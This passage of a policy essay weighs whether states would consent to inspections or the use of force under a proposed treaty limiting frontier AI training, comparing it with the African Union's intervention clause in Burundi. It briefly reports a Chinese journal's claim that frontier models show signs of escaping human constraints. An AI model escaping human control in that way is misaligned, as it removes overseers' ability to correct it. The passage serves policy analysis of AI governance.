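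If rivals might attack its data centres anyway, a state that accepts Article XII gives up less than it seems to. It would still give up the right to retaliate, and fear of retaliation is the main reason a rival would hesitate to attack a nuclear power. In return, it would get inspections that could convince rivals that an attack was unnecessary. Deterrence by sabotage doesn't include inspections, so a government that cannot see into a foreign data centre has to guess whether it is dangerous, and may bomb a harmless one.

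### How far governments had gone by late 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but about much less than intervention. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments did not settle on a name for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

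The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the US-China talks to cover how each side tests advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

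MIRI suggests that the two countries could reach its treaty in stages. They would start with joint promises and domestic tracking of chips, then add secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel belongs to the second stage. The announcements do not include notice of training runs, limits on training or inspections.

Chinese officials and party writers now speak openly about the risk of losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a MIRI collection of leaders' statements, includes a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that an intelligence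 explosion could threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone.

The remedies in the essay are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also wants others to respect each state's right to choose its own form of governance. Qing Yuan would start cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan favours working through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began work in Shanghai in 2026, and criticises export controls and "club-style" groups that bypass the UN. An Executive Council of two would look rather like such a group to everyone else. The journal is unlikely to have printed the essay against the leadership's wishes, although the essay is not a negotiating position.

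The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up an independent scientific panel on AI (China Daily, *Superintelligence development*, 2026). Such a panel can help governments agree on the facts, but it does not carry out inspections. In September 2026 several leaders used their UN speeches to call for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but asked for practical solutions.

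### Power over companies at home

Governments have moved faster to control their own companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Six American companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments give no foreign government a right to inspect or stop anything.

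Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that US government intervention also took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would let the government block risky training. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

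These powers apply to companies on a state's own territory. A government that can block a training run in California has not agreed that the Chinese government may do so, and it could even cite its own controls as a reason to refuse foreign ones. Still, a treaty would need such domestic powers, because a government cannot reliably promise to stop a run it has no legal power to stop.

### Why the leading states would probably refuse force

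The United States and China have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, and an agreement on frontier AI would restrict them more than any other state. The UN Charter is the best precedent for consenting to force in advance, since nearly every state has joined it. But the five permanent members joined knowing they could veto any action against themselves. Scher and colleagues cite no treaty in which a nuclear power gave others a right to use force on its territory.

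A strike on a data centre in China or the United States would risk a war between nuclear powers, so other states would have good reason not to carry out a clause allowing intervention, even if both countries had signed it. The African record gives little reason to expect that they would, since African governments avoided fighting strong armies.

Inspections raise a smaller version of the same problem. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention itself allows no such refusal. Data centres hold commercial and sometimes military secrets. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to object, and would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites. They admit that states might see this as unfair. It would also make it easier for a government to cheat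 at those sites.

Some of the other safeguards are hard to imagine under China's political system. The MIRI draft relies partly on whistleblowers, and would have governments offer asylum to people who report secret projects in other countries. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of another treaty plan, concludes that the plan is likely to struggle in China because it is based on a mistaken view of how one-party systems work. The Chinese government would probably see an asylum clause as an attempt to get its engineers to defect.

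The AI race between the United States and China is another obstacle to consent. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI. A president who wants to preserve that lead will be reluctant to sign away the right to use it, and a Chinese leader who thinks his country is catching up has a similar reason to wait before signing.

### What they might accept instead

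The best argument that states would accept intervention is that they would fear for their own safety. An African president who accepted Article 4(h) was protecting other countries' citizens and exposing his own government, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it along with all the others. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

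This works only if leaders believe in the danger. If one government thinks superintelligence would be controllable, it will want to win the race even if the other expects the race to end in disaster, and restraint will look like a trick. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop. The *Qiushi* essay suggests the worry has grown in Beijing, though Chinese leaders have not offered to limit training.

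A crisis could quickly make states more willing to accept intervention. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. African states adopted Article 4(h) after the Rwandan genocide, but even that shock did not lead them to use it. A government might also consent to intervention out of fear, and its successor might refuse to honour that consent once the fear has passed.

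States that fear AI would also still need to check that others are complying with an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can verify them. Martin and Kelly (2026) are optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

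Nuclear powers have accepted intrusive checks before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (AMC Insights, 2026). The inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the factories, but could not go inside. Both countries accepted these inspections without agreeing that the other could bomb a factory if its inspectors found something.

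Even demands much smaller than intervention can fail. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not scientific calculations. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. An AI agreement could similarly put strict limits on whatever satellites can see and none on the work inside the buildings.

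Verification has probably become harder since MIRI wrote its draft. Scher and colleagues designed the draft's checks mainly to catch the training of new models, which needs many connected chips. They thought it much harder to check that existing models are not being used for forbidden research, but in August 2025 they did not think those models could contribute much to it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Inspectors would now have to monitor how existing models are used as well as the training of new ones.

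The computing limits would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations set in November 2025 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ a year later to have the same effect, and the limit of 16 chips to about five. If governments did not stop these efficiency gains, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

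Within these limits, consent to inspection, chip controls and sanctions is much easier to imagine than consent to force. A government that regrets an inspection has lost some secrets, and sanctions or export controls can be lifted later. Chip controls also work mostly outside the accused state. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that TSMC uses, so a few governments could stop deliveries without sending anybody across a border. China objects to export controls because others impose them on it, so it might view them differently if they bound both sides.

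Scher and colleagues mention a more radical option that they leave out of their draft, in which the United States and China would each install a switch in the other's chip clusters that could shut them down permanently. A government could not easily withdraw this advance consent, because the shutdown would not depend on it letting anyone in or holding its fire. The switch would solve the problem inspectors faced in North Korea, but it would also let a rival cripple a country's AI in any dispute, including one over Taiwan or trade. Few governments would accept that risk unless they trusted the other side more than the United States and China trust each other, and with that much trust they would have less need for the switch.

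### Signatures from states with little to stop

Many other governments have no frontier programme, so they would give up little by signing. Scher and colleagues' proposal would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would threaten sanctions against states that stayed out. A state with no large training runs might reasonably take the benefits and expect the enforcement clause never to be used against it, as many African presidents probably did with Article 4(h).

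Such signatures would still have some value. The draft estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years, and early commitments from other states could prevent that. Some governments also want to know what the leading companies are doing. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) argues that the most capable models are often unreleased and that Canada and the European Union should demand visibility together. Such governments might accept inspectors at home in exchange for information about American laboratories.

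But the comparison with Article 4(h) can make signing look like a smaller concession than it is. A well-funded university laboratory owns about 16 H100s, and a cluster of that size is enough for the draft to reach many countries that have never trained a leading model. The draft also gives these countries no vote on the Executive Council, while exposing them to action by any single party. Burundi had a seat in the Assembly and could lobby the other members, whereas a small state accused of hiding chips would have to persuade the United States and China, and would have little leverage over either if they disagreed.

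Enforcement might therefore fall mainly on weak states, even though the strongest AI programmes are in other states. Article XII could fail through abuse because one government could use it alone, while the African Union has failed by not acting.

### A forbidden training run on Burundi's timetable

Suppose an AI treaty copies the steps of Article 4(h). Permanent staff report a breach, a council of fifteen governments issues an ultimatum, and only an assembly of all the members can authorise force. A monitored state then disconnects the cameras at a data centre with 100,000 H100s and starts a training run that the treaty forbids. Suppose also that the governments respond at the same speed as they did over Burundi, and that the run starts on the equivalent of 11 December 2015, the day of the attacks in Bujumbura.

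| Step | Date in the Burundi crisis | Days since the start | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run begins | 11 December | 0 | 0 |
| The council issues an ultimatum | 17 December | 6 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| The deadline passes | 21 December | 10 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| The council drops the threat | 29 January | 49 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

The run would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than six hours. It would have performed 26 times that many operations by the time of the ultimatum and about 210 times that many by the end, without the assembly ever having voted.

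AI would also advance elsewhere in the meantime. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The PSC took 43 days, or about 1.4 months, to go from ultimatum to retreat. In that time, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.3 (2^(1.4/3.6)), which would take the best public models from the 27 hours they had reached on METR's newer tasks to about 35.

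AI would advance further during longer procedures. The UN's first inquiry into Libya took just under four months, and AI time horizons (the length of tasks that AI systems can complete) would roughly double in that time. They would grow about tenfold during the year's notice that a state must give to leave the African Union or MIRI's proposed agreement.

The timing favours putting inspectors at the site before anything goes wrong, with the power to pause a run. A council that starts deliberating after the run begins could not keep this state under the limit. Even MIRI's draft would give the state 36 hours just to acknowledge a question. Article XII allows a party to act at once in an emergency, but that government would then decide alone, on the evidence it has that day.

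Governments did not want to fight Burundi's army, so a shorter timetable would only have made them back down sooner. The example therefore does not show that a faster procedure would have stopped the run. A state with 100,000 advanced chips would probably be harder to coerce than Burundi was.

The factor of 1.3 describes the trend among public models. It does not measure danger or how fast one secret project is improving. An effective treaty would also slow the trend. The figures in the table assume that the state can keep all its chips working on one run, which is difficult. The number of operations used in training does not show what the finished model can do. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would have used less computing than DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released to the public in January 2025.

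### Thresholds and massacres

The largest difference between the two kinds of clause is that the crimes in Article 4(h) have legal definitions that courts have applied for decades, while MIRI's limits are, by its own account, guesses. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose a cautious figure. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, also calls its numbers best guesses, kept in to make the text feel more concrete.

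A threshold of 10²⁴ operations for AI training runs would be easier to verify than a legal definition such as genocide. Inspectors with access to the chips can count operations, whereas a finding of genocide requires proof of what the killers intended. Governments therefore could not dispute whether a run had passed the threshold in the way they disputed whether the killings in Darfur were genocide. They could still argue that passing it did no harm, which would be true of many runs.

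The number would also have to change as methods improved. Under the draft, the technical staff could revise the limits unless the Council objected, and in an emergency their director could change key limits for up to thirty days without approval. A state would therefore be consenting to the use of force against it for conduct that was legal when it signed. Lawyers such as Johnston, who regard open-ended consent to force as void, would object to this more strongly than to Article 4(h).

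Even the meaning of "superintelligence", which the treaty forbids, is in dispute. Bello points out that Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" to mean the same technologies as artificial intelligence. An American official who applied that definition to a ban on superintelligence would have to ban all AI. Negotiators could write their own definition, but they would first have to agree which abilities they feared.

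Harm from a massacre is also visible. In Bujumbura there were bodies in the streets, and governments still said that they lacked evidence. States would have to invoke an AI clause before any harm occurred, based on a prediction that experts dispute. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. That may be enough reason to stop a training run, but the accused government could honestly reply that its project would most likely hurt nobody. If the prediction was right and other governments waited for proof, it might be too late for them to act.

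The African record may be too pessimistic a guide in one respect. Inaction over Burundi and Darfur mostly hurt people who lived there, while most of the presidents who had to decide were safe in other countries. If governments believed that a foreign training run might kill their own citizens, they would have a much stronger reason to stop it than the Assembly has ever had to intervene. They would also have less reason to wait for the target state's consent or for a vote.
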